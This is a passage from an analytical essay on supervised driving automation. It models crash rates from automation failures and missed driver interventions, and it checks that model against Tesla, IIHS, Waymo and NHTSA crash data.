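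Under the model, both parts of that forecast could be true. Someone who has 10 crashes per million miles when driving manually would be slightly safer in the example's car, at 8.7. A careful driver with a manual rate of 1 would crash almost nine times as often in it. This assumes that both supervise the car equally well, which is doubtful because a reckless driver may well be a careless supervisor too.

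### Why a car that seems flawless can be worse than a person

Without a human to correct it, the car in the example would crash once every 10,000 miles, while a person driving manually crashes once every 500,000. The automation alone would therefore crash 50 times as often as a person, and the car's owner has almost no way of noticing this.

At 10,000 miles a year, 500,000 miles is 50 years of driving. If the automation failed once in 25 years, an owner might never see a failure, yet the car alone would still crash twice as often as a person. A car that fails anywhere between once in 10,000 miles and once in 500,000 miles can seem flawless to its owner, even though it would crash more often than the owner if it drove without human help.

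It may still seem odd that a competent driver and fairly competent automation can do worse together than the driver alone. The reason is that supervising is a different task from driving. Suppose that the road presents H hazards per million miles, each of which would end in a crash without the right response. A person driving by hand mishandles a fraction h of them, so m = Hh. The automation mishandles a fraction a, so λ = Ha, and the supervising driver fails to correct a fraction q of those. With s = 0, supervised driving is worse than manual driving when Haq > Hh, or

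q > h/a

If people supervised as well as they drove, q would equal h. Supervised driving could then never be worse than manual driving, because each hazard would get a second check and a can't exceed 1.

With an invented H of 10,000, or one hazard every 100 miles, the person in the running example mishandles 0.02% of hazards and the automation mishandles 1%. The limit on q is again 2%, so this person could be 100 times worse at supervising than at driving and still break even. With q at 8.7%, the person is more than 400 times worse. The gap can be this large because q and h measure responses to different situations. The hazards that reach a supervisor are those the automation mishandled, and they may be harder than average. The supervisor also has to respond late, when the car is already doing the wrong thing. The automation creates some of these hazards itself, such as when it swerves to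 avoid an imaginary obstacle.

### When the automation alone is safer than a person

The miss probability q cannot exceed 1, so λq cannot exceed the critical failure rate λ. If λ is below the manual crash rate, then λq is too, even if the supervisor misses every failure. Supervised driving could then be worse than manual driving only because of the other crashes, s.

Those other crashes have two sources. Let s₀ be the rate of crashes that would happen even with an empty driver's seat, such as being hit from behind, and s₁ the rate of crashes that the driver causes by a needless or clumsy intervention. The crash rates are then

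automation alone: λ + s₀

supervised driving: λq + s₀ + s₁

Subtracting one from the other shows that a supervisor makes the car safer than it would be alone only if

λ(1 − q) > s₁

The left-hand side is the rate of crashes the supervisor prevents, and the right-hand side is the rate of crashes the supervisor causes. In the running example, the supervisor prevents 91 crashes per million miles, so an occasional clumsy intervention hardly matters. But if λ is 1 and a bored driver misses 90% of failures, the driver prevents only one crash every 10 million miles, and causing one over the same distance would cancel the benefit. As the automation improves, the supervisor will at some point cause more crashes than they prevent.

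Some cars already appear to be safer without a supervisor than human drivers are. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared human drivers with Waymo's Level 4 cars, which drive themselves in approved areas and need no person as a backup. Waymo's cars were involved in crashes serious enough to report to the police at a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. In the model's terms, λ + s₀ is about a third of m. If m were 2 crashes per million miles, a perfect supervisor could prevent at most 0.64 of them, and an inattentive one could do harm only by intervening.

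The Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. This suggests that good automation lowers λ more easily than s₀. Teoh and colleagues had to judge from written accounts which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police, so the 68% figure depends partly on their judgement. They also limit their result to the driverless cars they studied, so it gives no reason to think that any Level 2 car on sale would be safer than a person if it drove unsupervised.

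### When better automation raises the risk

The claim that a supervised car is more dangerous than manual driving is different from the claim that it becomes more dangerous as its automation improves. Tech Times' *Tesla Full Self-Driving Crash Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) conflates the two. It describes Krikorian's warning of a "supervision trap", in which near-perfect automation encourages drivers to relax, then says that FSD's smooth operation increases risk in a way that less reliable systems do not. The article gives no crash rates to support this comparison, and the completed example doesn't support it either because it has only one value of λ.

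Suppose that an improvement lowers the failure rate from λ₁ to λ₂, and that the miss probability rises from q₁ to q₂ as drivers relax. If other crashes stay the same, the crash rate rises when λ₂q₂ > λ₁q₁. Dividing both sides by λ₂q₁ gives

improvement raises risk when q₂/q₁ > λ₁/λ₂

For crashes to increase, the miss probability must therefore grow by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. If failures become ten times rarer and complacent drivers miss five times as large a share of them, crashes still halve, even though the drivers have become much worse supervisors.

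| Critical failures per million miles (λ) | Miss probability q | Growth in q from the row above | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 30 times | 3 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 17 times | 5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 8 times | 4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.25 times | 0.9 |

*Invented numbers, separate from the running example, with s = 0.*

The failure rate λ falls tenfold from each row to the next, so crashes rise when q grows more than tenfold and fall when it grows less. The three middle rows have higher crash rates than the manual rate of 2. In the last of them, where λ = 10, the typical owner would see one critical failure in ten years. The bottom row is safer than manual driving even though its driver catches only one failure in ten, because automation with λ = 1 is safer than a person even without a driver's help.

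The top row is the weak point of this illustration because it is realistic only if drivers miss just one critical failure in 10,000. Even in the simulator experiment by Mole and colleagues, where failures came in quick succession, drivers left the road in 0.25% of trials. If drivers missed 0.25% of failures at λ = 10,000, they would have 25 crashes per million miles, and the least reliable automation would be by far the most dangerous. Leaving a simulated road is not the same as crashing, so the true miss rate could be lower. But any q above 0.05% would make the top row worse than the peak of 5 crashes. Improving the automation can therefore raise risk only if drivers are extraordinarily good at catching frequent failures, or if the comparison starts from automation that is already quite reliable.

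Since q₂ cannot exceed 1, the new crash rate cannot exceed λ₂, so an improvement must reduce crashes if it brings λ₂ below the old crash rate, λ₁q₁. In the running example, any λ below 8.7 would reduce crashes even if every driver fell asleep. The 25-fold improvement that Tesla claimed for version 15 of FSD would bring λ down to 4, which would guarantee fewer crashes than before, but not fewer than manual driving.

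The limit is tighter if only the attentive share falls. Halving λ to 50 in the running example would increase crashes only if q rose above 17.4%, which requires A to fall from 80% to below about 31%. A driver who is never attentive has a q of only 23%, because they still look up and act after a median of 4 seconds. Cutting λ by more than a factor of 2.6 would therefore reduce crashes however far A fell. A cut that large could increase crashes only if drivers became slower as well as less often attentive, for instance by falling asleep, which the example ignores.

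### Koopman and Osyk's model of test driving

Koopman and Osyk gave the best-known version of the argument that improving the automation can raise risk. They considered tests of self-driving cars on public roads with a trained safety driver at the wheel. The rate of uncorrected failures is again λq, where q covers both reacting too late and reacting in time but wrongly. They argued that a developer must show three things before testing: that the safety driver is alert and can respond in time, that the safety driver can manage the failure, and that the automation fails in a way that people can supervise. The third condition is unusual because it means that the lowest available failure rate is not always the best one for a supervised test car.

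Their model describes five regions, from the least to the most mature automation.

| How often the automation fails | What happens to the supervisor |
|---|---|
| Every few seconds, dangerously | Should end the test, because the car is not ready for public roads |
| Moderately often | Stays alert, but may choose or carry out the wrong response, and eventually tires |
| Infrequently | Loses focus and responds late or wrongly |
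| Very infrequently, and the car detects most failures | Is fairly disengaged, but warnings and the rarity of failures compensate |
| Essentially never | Is there in case "never" turns out to be wrong, and is very hard to evaluate |

*The five regions described by Koopman and Osyk.*

They expected the supervisor to become less reliable with each step down this list. The danger is greatest in the middle, where the automation fails infrequently. They called this region the "valley of degraded supervision". Failures there are still common enough to cause many crashes but too rare to keep anyone alert. They advised making supervision stricter as the automation enters this region, although a developer who sees the car improving will be tempted to relax it.

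Koopman and Osyk illustrated the model with two hypothetical curves. In one, supervision deteriorates quickly, and the test car is less safe than a conventional car for part of its development. In the other, supervision holds up better, and overall safety stays high enough throughout. The curves show that the result depends on the supervisor, but not which curve real supervisors follow.

The second region looks less safe than described when we put rough numbers on it. A supervisor there expects another failure within seconds or minutes. At 50 mph, one failure every five minutes is 240,000 failures per million miles. If all of these were critical, the supervisor could miss only one in 120,000 and still match a manual rate of 2 per million miles. Testing at that stage can be safe only if nearly all the failures are harmless, or if the developer keeps the car away from traffic.

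*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) later repeated the argument, using the same product of two rates and also stating that supervisors' ability varies non-linearly with the failure rate. It proposes a measure of safety drivers' attention and reports that, on real-world data, this measure agreed with established research on complacency. This supports the view that attention declines, but whether improving the automation raises risk depends on how fast the miss probability grows.

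Koopman and Osyk suggested that a similar analysis could apply to semi-autonomous cars sold to the public. The equation stays the same, but the supervisor is the car's owner instead of a safety driver, who is trained, works set hours and can be dismissed for using a phone. An owner would probably lose focus at a higher car failure rate than a safety driver would, which would widen the valley.

### The unsafe valley

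Flemisch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They describe an "unsafe valley of automation", where safety dips somewhere between manual and fully automated driving because drivers trust the car too much. The name comes from the uncanny valley in robotics, the idea that people find robots more unsettling when they look almost human. Flemisch's drawing of the valley appears in *Automated Vehicles*, a De Gruyter article he wrote with four co-authors.

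The article's example for the side of the valley nearer to manual driving is a partly automated car that its drivers mistake for a highly automated one, such as the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which was involved in a fatal crash in 2016. Its example for the side nearer to full automation is a car that lets its driver look away but has no adequate way of stopping safely if the driver cannot respond, for example because of a sudden illness.

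These examples affect different parts of the model. Mistaking a Level 2 car for a Level 3 car lowers A, the attentive share. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, make the same distinction by classifying a car according to what its driver is doing. They give the driver's monitoring a value between 0, for someone asleep, and 1, for someone fully aware of the surroundings. A driver who no longer watches continuously moves the car into a different state, even though the software and the driver's legal duty have not changed. The missing safe stop raises λ, because without it an ignored takeover request ends in a crash rather than just a delay.

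The horizontal axis is the degree of automation in Flemisch's valley and how rarely the automation fails in Koopman and Osyk's. These can change separately. A software update may halve the failures of a Level 2 car but leave it at Level 2, and a new Level 3 car may do more of the driving than a Level 2 car but fail more often. Evidence that people perform worse as the degree of automation rises, such as the 18 experiments Onnasch and colleagues combined, is therefore more directly relevant to Flemisch's valley than to Koopman and Osyk's.

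Lu and colleagues cite Flemisch's valley to support the view that the middle levels of automation, where people are expected to monitor the car, may be the most hazardous. The valley was originally a drawing, with no equation or crash rates. The De Gruyter paper argues that the danger should not stop the development of automation, and that research has already found ways to bridge the valley.

*To automate or not to automate* (2023), a brief review of human-factors research, recommends a "cliff-edge" principle, under which designers should hold back the full capabilities of their automation and keep the person in control until the automation can do the whole task. In the model's terms, the car should go straight from manual driving to automation with λ below m − s.

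The review presents this as a growing consensus among researchers, which is weaker support than a measured crash rate would be. Following the principle would also mean holding back supervised cars whose drivers keep q below the break-even limit, even though those cars would prevent crashes now. The model supports the cliff edge only where drivers cannot keep q that low. That support doesn't depend on risk rising as the automation improves, since a car can be more dangerous than manual driving throughout its development even if every update makes it a little safer.

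### How steeply the miss probability rises

Whether better automation raises crash risk depends on how strongly drivers respond to a change in the failure rate λ. Suppose q is proportional to λ^(−β), where β measures the strength of that response. Crashes are then proportional to λ^(1−β). As automation improves, crashes fall if β is below 1, stay the same if it is exactly 1, and, if it is above 1, rise until q nears its maximum.

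In the two economic models of care discussed earlier, β was 1, so that improvement changed nothing, or 0.5, so that it helped. An equally reasonable formula gives the opposite result. Let q = (1 − x)², where x is the driver's level of care and runs from 0 to 1, so that complete care catches every failure. The cheapest choice for the driver is then

q = (k/(2λL))²

where k is the cost of care and L is the driver's loss from a crash, as before. This makes β equal to 2, so halving λ quadruples q and doubles the crashes. With the earlier invented ratio k/L = 5, a cut in λ from 10 to 5 raises crashes from about 0.6 to 1.25 per million miles. At λ = 2.5 the driver stops taking care altogether and has 2.5 crashes. Only improvements beyond that point reduce crashes.

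The driver still benefits from each of these improvements because the saved effort is worth more to them than avoiding the extra crashes. Other road users face the extra crashes but don't benefit from the saved effort. In economic terms, better automation can therefore raise crash risk, but it doesn't have to.

Habit leads to a similar uncertainty. Suppose that each critical failure makes the driver wary for the next 1,000 miles, after which the driver becomes bored again. A wary driver misses 0.1% of failures and a bored one 5%. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per million miles, the chance that the driver is bored when the next one occurs is e^(−λ/1,000). Improving the automation from λ = 10,000 to λ = 1,000 then almost doubles the crash rate, because a much larger share of failures occur when the driver is bored.

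Suppose instead that the wariness lasts 1,000 miles on average but is equally likely to wear off at any moment. The chance that the driver is bored at the next failure becomes 1/(1 + λ/1,000). Some drivers relax early, so a few are bored even when failures are frequent, and the increase in risk disappears.

| Critical failures per million miles (λ) | Crashes if wariness lasts exactly 1,000 miles | Crashes if it lasts 1,000 miles on average |
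|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 54.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.0 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

*Crashes per million miles, with invented numbers and s = 0.*

In both versions, a bored driver misses more failures, and boredom follows a long run without trouble. The versions differ on whether better automation is more dangerous, because of a detail that few experiments could detect. So although there is good evidence that drivers become complacent, it is not enough to show that improving the automation raises risk.

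Measuring the slope requires values of q at two or more failure rates, for similar drivers facing similar failures. Most takeover experiments use only one rate, which is unrealistically high. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, a simulated Level 2 car silently steered towards a collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial. Participants had also been told that the system might cause collisions and that they needed to intervene. This suited the study's aim of examining how people exercise control when automation fails silently. But it shows how people respond when they expect a failure within minutes, at a failure rate far higher than that of a car that fails once a year.

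None of the experiments covered here gives a curve of q against λ that could be used to calculate β at the failure rates of a car on sale. The studies of vigilance and habit measured how attention changed over 40 minutes or a month while the automation's failure rate stayed the same. The meta-analysis of degrees of automation reported only correlations.

A direct test would take millions of miles of driving. Suppose that λ falls from 100 to 50. Crashes halve if q stays at 5%, but don't fall at all if q doubles to 10%. Telling these two values of q apart, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, takes about 430 critical failures at each value of λ. That means driving 4.3 million miles with the less reliable software and 8.6 million with the more reliable software.

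No simulator study could cover such distances, but a large carmaker's fleet easily does. Tesla's 9.48 billion miles with FSD on would include almost a million critical failures at λ = 100. The company could estimate q for successive versions of its software by simulating what would have happened without each takeover and counting the crashes that drivers failed to prevent. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a new version changes the kinds of failures as well as their number, and its owners have had more time to get used to the car.

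## Checking the prediction against crash records

The completed running example predicts 8.7 crashes per million miles with the automation on, compared with 2 for manual driving. Crash records can test a prediction like this even when λ and q are unknown, because it concerns only the total, λq + s. Comparable manual driving is hard to find, however, because owners choose when to switch the automation on and mostly do so on easy roads.

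### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares crashes per mile with the automation on to the manual crash rate m on the same roads, in similar weather and traffic. The cars and drivers must be comparable, and both rates must use the same definition of a crash. None of the comparisons below meets all these conditions.

How a crash is defined can change the crash rate almost a hundredfold. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) gives rates from a study that recorded 3,500 US drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. After weighting for age, these drivers had 26 crashes per million miles if minor ones count, 6.7 if only crashes serious enough for a police report count, and 0.27 if only those that set off an airbag count. If a company counted airbag crashes for its own cars and police-reportable crashes for everyone else's, its cars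 would seem about 25 times safer even if they were identical to the others.

The test also needs a rule for crashes that happen just after the automation switches off. If the driver grabs the wheel a second before impact, the car is in manual mode when it crashes. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot, its older Level 2 system, if Autopilot was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter demanding data from Tesla, uses 15 seconds. If the window is too short, failed takeovers count as manual crashes, which lowers the crash rate for automated driving and raises the rate for manual driving. Lengthening the window reduces this error, but going too far attributes crashes to the automation that were caused by the driver's mistakes after taking over.

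Some crashes are hard to assign under any rule. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. In the model, this crash would belong under s.

The right manual baseline depends on the question. An owner deciding whether to switch on the automation needs the crash rate of the same car, driven by hand on the same road with its emergency braking still active. The break-even condition uses this baseline. A national average crash rate is useful for other questions, such as whether to replace an old car with a new one.

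The running example uses m = 2, which is an average for all roads and too high for a car that uses its automation only on freeways. In Goodall's data, police-reportable crashes happen on freeways at 58% of the rate for all roads. That would lower m to about 1.2, so the driver would have to catch almost 99 failures in 100 instead of 98.

### How road type changes Autopilot's record

In 2018, Tesla began publishing the average distance between crashes with Autopilot on, and when people drove by hand with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. In the figures for July 2018 to March 2021, which Goodall reanalysed, the crash rate was on average 43% lower with Autopilot.

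Road type can explain most of this difference. In an MIT study of 25 Teslas with Autopilot, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of the miles driven by hand. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In the recordings of 3,500 drivers, police-reportable crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on freeways.

For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures give 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. If the freeway rate is f, the rate on other roads is 2.01f, so

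0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9

This gives f = 22.32. Goodall then calculated what the crash rate would be if 28% of Autopilot's miles were on freeways, as they were for the recorded drivers:

0.28 × 22.32 + 0.72 × 2.01 × 22.32 = 38.6

The same calculation barely changes the manual rate, because Tesla owners driving by hand already had nearly this mix of roads.

| Period | Autopilot | By hand with active safety | Autopilot compared with manual |
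|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021, as reported | 23.9 | 48.8 | 51% lower |
| Early 2021, adjusted for roads | 38.6 | 49.5 | 22% lower |
| Late 2019, as reported | 32.6 | 47.6 | 32% lower |
| Late 2019, adjusted for roads | 52.6 | 48.3 | 9% higher |
| Average of 11 quarters, as reported | | | 43% lower |
| Average of 11 quarters, adjusted | | | 10% lower |

*Crashes per 100 million miles, from Goodall's reanalysis. Early 2021 is the first quarter and late 2019 the last.*

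Adjusting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about another 11%. Nearly half of Tesla owners in a 2018 survey were between 55 and 74, and fewer than 1% were under 25, the age group that crashes most. The adjustment affects comparisons between Tesla owners and all US drivers, but not the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall applied the same owners' ages to both.

The 10% figure depends heavily on the estimate that crashes are 2.01 times as frequent per mile off the freeway as on it. Autopilot's advantage would disappear if that ratio were 2.3 and would stay at the full 43% if it were 1. Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint. Among the recorded drivers, airbag crashes were about as common per mile on freeways as elsewhere, which would support Tesla's original figure, but there were only about nine such crashes. Goodall used the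 broader group of police-reportable crashes, which gives a more stable ratio but includes many crashes that Tesla wouldn't count.

Other biases probably make Autopilot look safer than it was. Drivers often switch it off to change lanes or leave the freeway, both riskier than staying in lane, and bad weather can prevent its use. But if Autopilot had the running example's ratio of more than four, these biases would have to make it look almost five times safer than it was to produce Goodall's result. The result is therefore evidence against a ratio that high for the Autopilot of those years, though it doesn't show whether the system was slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than manual driving.

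Tesla changed its categories in 2021, and Goodall concluded that later figures were not comparable with the earlier ones. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reported that Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 without it for the third quarter of 2025. Nedelea (2025), in *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More*, pointed out that Autopilot's crash rate had risen for three quarters in a row. Without data on roads, we can infer little about the automation from either the large gap or the recent rise.

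### Separating emergency braking from automated steering

Automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes by itself. It acts only when a collision is close, and it works whether or not the driver has switched on the automation. If a study compares new Level 2 cars with older cars that have neither feature, its estimate of the automated steering's benefit will include crashes that emergency braking prevented.

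The Highway Loss Data Institute, the insurance-data partner of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared cars of the same make with different equipment to separate the effects of their driver-assistance features (summarised in IIHS, 2024). Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with emergency braking and a collision warning had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, brought no further benefit, and neither did ProPILOT Assist, which adds automated steering. BMW and Mini cars had 13% fewer such claims with emergency braking and 25% fewer when they also had adaptive cruise control, but BMW's Level 2 system brought no significant further reduction.

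Insurance claims do not show whether the automation was on. If owners used it for 10% of their miles and it had the running example's crash rates, their total crashes would rise by about a third. That would probably be visible in data from insurers covering 85% of US private passenger vehicles. If they used it for only 1% of their miles, the rise would be 3%, which could easily go unnoticed. A benefit is harder to detect, because halving the crash rate over 10% of miles would cut the total by only 5%.

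Jessica Cicchino of IIHS used police reports from 17 states to look for a benefit that overall crash rates might not show. She examined only the types of crash that Level 2 automation might prevent, and separated freeways from other roads. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had a rear-end crash rate 49% lower than Rogues without crash-avoidance features. The rate was 54% lower for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% lower for those with ProPILOT, Nissan's Level 2 system.

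Better headlights may explain some of the apparent benefit of automated steering in the Rogues. That benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use ProPILOT, as on fast ones. The differences were greatest in the dark, and Cicchino found that the Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights. She found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes in the BMWs.

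Her comparison is also evidence against a large harm. If drivers had used ProPILOT for 30% of their freeway miles with the running example's crash rates, their freeway crashes would have doubled, so the cars could not have done equally well on both types of road. Nobody knows how much these drivers used the system, and results for cars from 2013 to 2019 may not apply to newer ones. Still, the evidence points to an effect close to zero, and IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature".

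Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) describes a newer study of Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023 that strengthens the case for emergency braking. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports a 13% fall in the rate of property-damage claims with emergency braking alone. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles* (2026) reports a fall of up to 39% with bundles of features. These bundles combine several kinds of warning and assistance, so the 39% doesn't measure the effect of automated steering.

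Emergency braking lowers m, which makes manual driving harder to beat. It also lowers λ when it stops the car after the main driving software has made a mistake. If it cut m by 13% and left λ unchanged, the limit on q in the running example would fall from 2% to about 1.7%.

### Tesla's published rates for FSD

Tesla's newer system, FSD, has a far larger record. In February 2026 the company reported 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. The count quoted earlier, 1,579 over 9.48 billion miles, works out to one per 6.0 million miles. Tesla's definition of a major collision involves an airbag deployment, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*.

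Electrek reports that Tesla contrasts the February figure with one major collision per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold difference. Most of this difference is unrelated to automated steering. In Tesla's November 2025 figures, reported in TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter*, the distance between major collisions was 699,000 miles for the average US driver, 2.3 million for Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, and 5.1 million for Teslas using FSD. The overall ratio of 7.3 is the product of 3.3 and 2.2. The factor of 3.3 is the difference between two groups who both steer by hand, and it reflects differences in cars, drivers and methods of counting. Only the factor of 2.2, between Teslas driven by hand and Teslas using FSD, could be due to FSD.

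Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that Tesla's US average describes cars more than 12 years old, and dismisses the company's report as "marketing puffery". The average crash rate also seems too high. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the closing report of its Autopilot investigation, found that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. About 3.3 vehicles per million miles are in police-reported crashes, so roughly 0.6 per million miles are in crashes with an airbag deployment, or one per 1.7 million miles. Tesla's figure is about 2.5 times that rate. It may include crashes that would not count as major for Tesla's own cars, or an allowance for unreported crashes.

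Road type can't easily explain the remaining factor of 2.2. In November 2025, 36% of FSD miles were off the highway. If 70% of manual miles were too, as in the MIT study, adjusting for road type with Goodall's method would still give FSD about 44% fewer major collisions than manual driving. Even if every crash happened off the highway, the mix of roads could explain a factor of only 0.70/0.36, or 1.9. However, the 70% comes from cars around Boston in 2018, and Tesla owners may now drive manually mostly where they don't trust FSD.

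NHTSA found that Tesla does not learn of every crash, even severe ones, because the car needs a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna to report it. These missing crashes probably affect the comparison between manual and automated driving less than they affect the crash rates themselves, since reporting should fail in similar ways in both modes. A greater concern is that drivers choose when to take over. A driver who takes over before a confusing junction moves a risky stretch of road from the automated miles to the manual ones.

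FSD's record may also be changing. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of Tesla, reports that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. It also counts 950 airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance in January to September 2026. Of these, 414 were on non-highway roads, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 were on highways, up 160%. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage. At Goodall's ratio, the shift toward non-highway driving would raise the crash rate by only about 4%, so a much larger rise would need another explanation. But the crash counts cover all of Tesla's driver assistance, so dividing them by FSD miles would give the wrong rate.

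Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European approval, uses the better baseline of manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It also reports more than 230,000 fixed-route tests without a safety-critical event. Each test is one encounter with a road feature such as a traffic light or roundabout. If a car meets ten such features per mile, the tests cover 23,000 miles, and a car with λ = 100 would have a 10% chance of driving that far without a critical failure.

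A test based on deaths would depend less on definitions. At the 2025 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about 104 deaths in 9.48 billion miles. That is enough for a rough comparison, but the comparison also needs a reliable count of deaths with FSD on. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal records in November 2026, and questioned how much the public can learn from records with so much removed.

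### Robotaxis with safety monitors

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with human safety monitors on board, so they seem to offer a direct test of supervised automation on city streets. Tesla reported 14 crashes in the first eight months (Bloomberg, 2026). Electrek estimated that this was one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers (cited in Fortune, 2026).

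The estimate equals 17.5 crashes per million miles, but several of the crashes were very minor, such as a car backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph. People rarely report such bumps. When minor crashes were included, the 3,500 recorded drivers had 32 crashes per million miles off the freeway, so by that standard the robotaxis crashed about half as often as people. This comparison may favor the robotaxis, because analysts watching video can find contacts that a company would never report. But Electrek's mileage covered only paid trips, which makes the robotaxis' rate too high. Depending on the human baseline, the same 14 crashes put the supervised robotaxis' crash rate at about four times the human rate or about half of it.

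IIHS avoided this problem in the Waymo study described earlier by counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Outsiders can't easily do this for Tesla, because the company withholds its crash descriptions as confidential business information, according to another Fortune article (2026).

The latest federal data list 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes, with a median speed of 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Some of these cars had safety monitors and others had nobody in charge, so we can't use the total to judge supervision. Tesla also reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles up to mid-October 2026, which excludes all miles with monitors. At the US average of about 0.53 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have a one in five chance of covering that distance without one.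 In July, Compton (2026) reported an earlier company claim in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, a distance a human driver would have about an 82% chance of covering without an injury crash.

Robotaxi records contain clear examples of crashes during human intervention. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes five collisions after a remote operator took control, including one with a metal fence at 8 mph. If the car was otherwise safe, these belong under s₁, the crashes that the human backup causes. Tesla does not publish the number of remote interventions, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often they end in a crash.

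### What investigators found in individual crashes

Crash investigations provide details that overall crash rates leave out. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Likely term in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's front hit something in its path | 211 | 13 | λq |
| Car lost its grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 | 0 | λq |
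| Driver accidentally switched off the steering | 111 | 0 | s |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 | s |
| FSD Beta was in use | 75 | 1 | Unclear |
| Other | 37 | 0 | Unclear |
| Autopilot not fully on, or unrelated to the crash | 81 | 7 | None |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 | Unclear |

*NHTSA's counts, with an approximate assignment to the terms of the basic equation.*

Of the 632 crashes in the first four rows, 44% belong under s, so the running example is unrealistic in setting s to zero. In the 111 accidental overrides, the driver turned the wheel enough to cancel the automated steering, but the cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane, often without the driver realising that nobody was steering.

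The frontal crashes fit the model's description of a missed failure. In 109 of them, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those. At 70 mph, a driver who brakes hard for a stationary obstacle needs about 2 seconds of this time for braking, which leaves a time budget B of at least 3 seconds. Yet among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. They had all met Tesla's driver engagement requirements at the time.

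These percentages are not estimates of q, because NHTSA looked only at crashes. Even if drivers had caught 99.9% of critical failures, the 0.1% they missed could have produced the same percentages. Crashes also overrepresent inattention, as the running example showed. NHTSA based its conclusion on a pattern of crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided, not on a simple comparison of crash rates. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023. When NHTSA closed the case, it opened another inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

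A later NHTSA investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), concerns warning coverage, c. It examined nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect that its cameras could not see properly, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla believed an update to its detection system might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA also suspected gaps in Tesla's data had led to under-reporting. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

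These failures were effectively silent, but c can't be estimated from nine crashes because the sample excludes cases where a timely warning prevented a crash.

NHTSA closed an inquiry into sudden, needless braking by Teslas after finding that the demonstrated hazard was low, although it did not rule out a defect. Such braking could add to s if a following car hits the Tesla, but this finding suggests that it adds little.

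### How a low crash rate can hide a high miss probability

NHTSA found that some drivers failed to react to obvious hazards, but the published crash rates show no sign of a fourfold increase. Both can be true if critical failures are rare on the roads where people use the automation, since a driver could then miss a large share of them and still have few crashes.

| Type of road | Critical failures per million miles | Miss probability q | Crashes with automation | Crashes by hand |
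|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 1 |
| Other roads | 100 | 10% | 10 | 2 |

*Crashes per million miles, with invented numbers separate from the running example and s = 0.*

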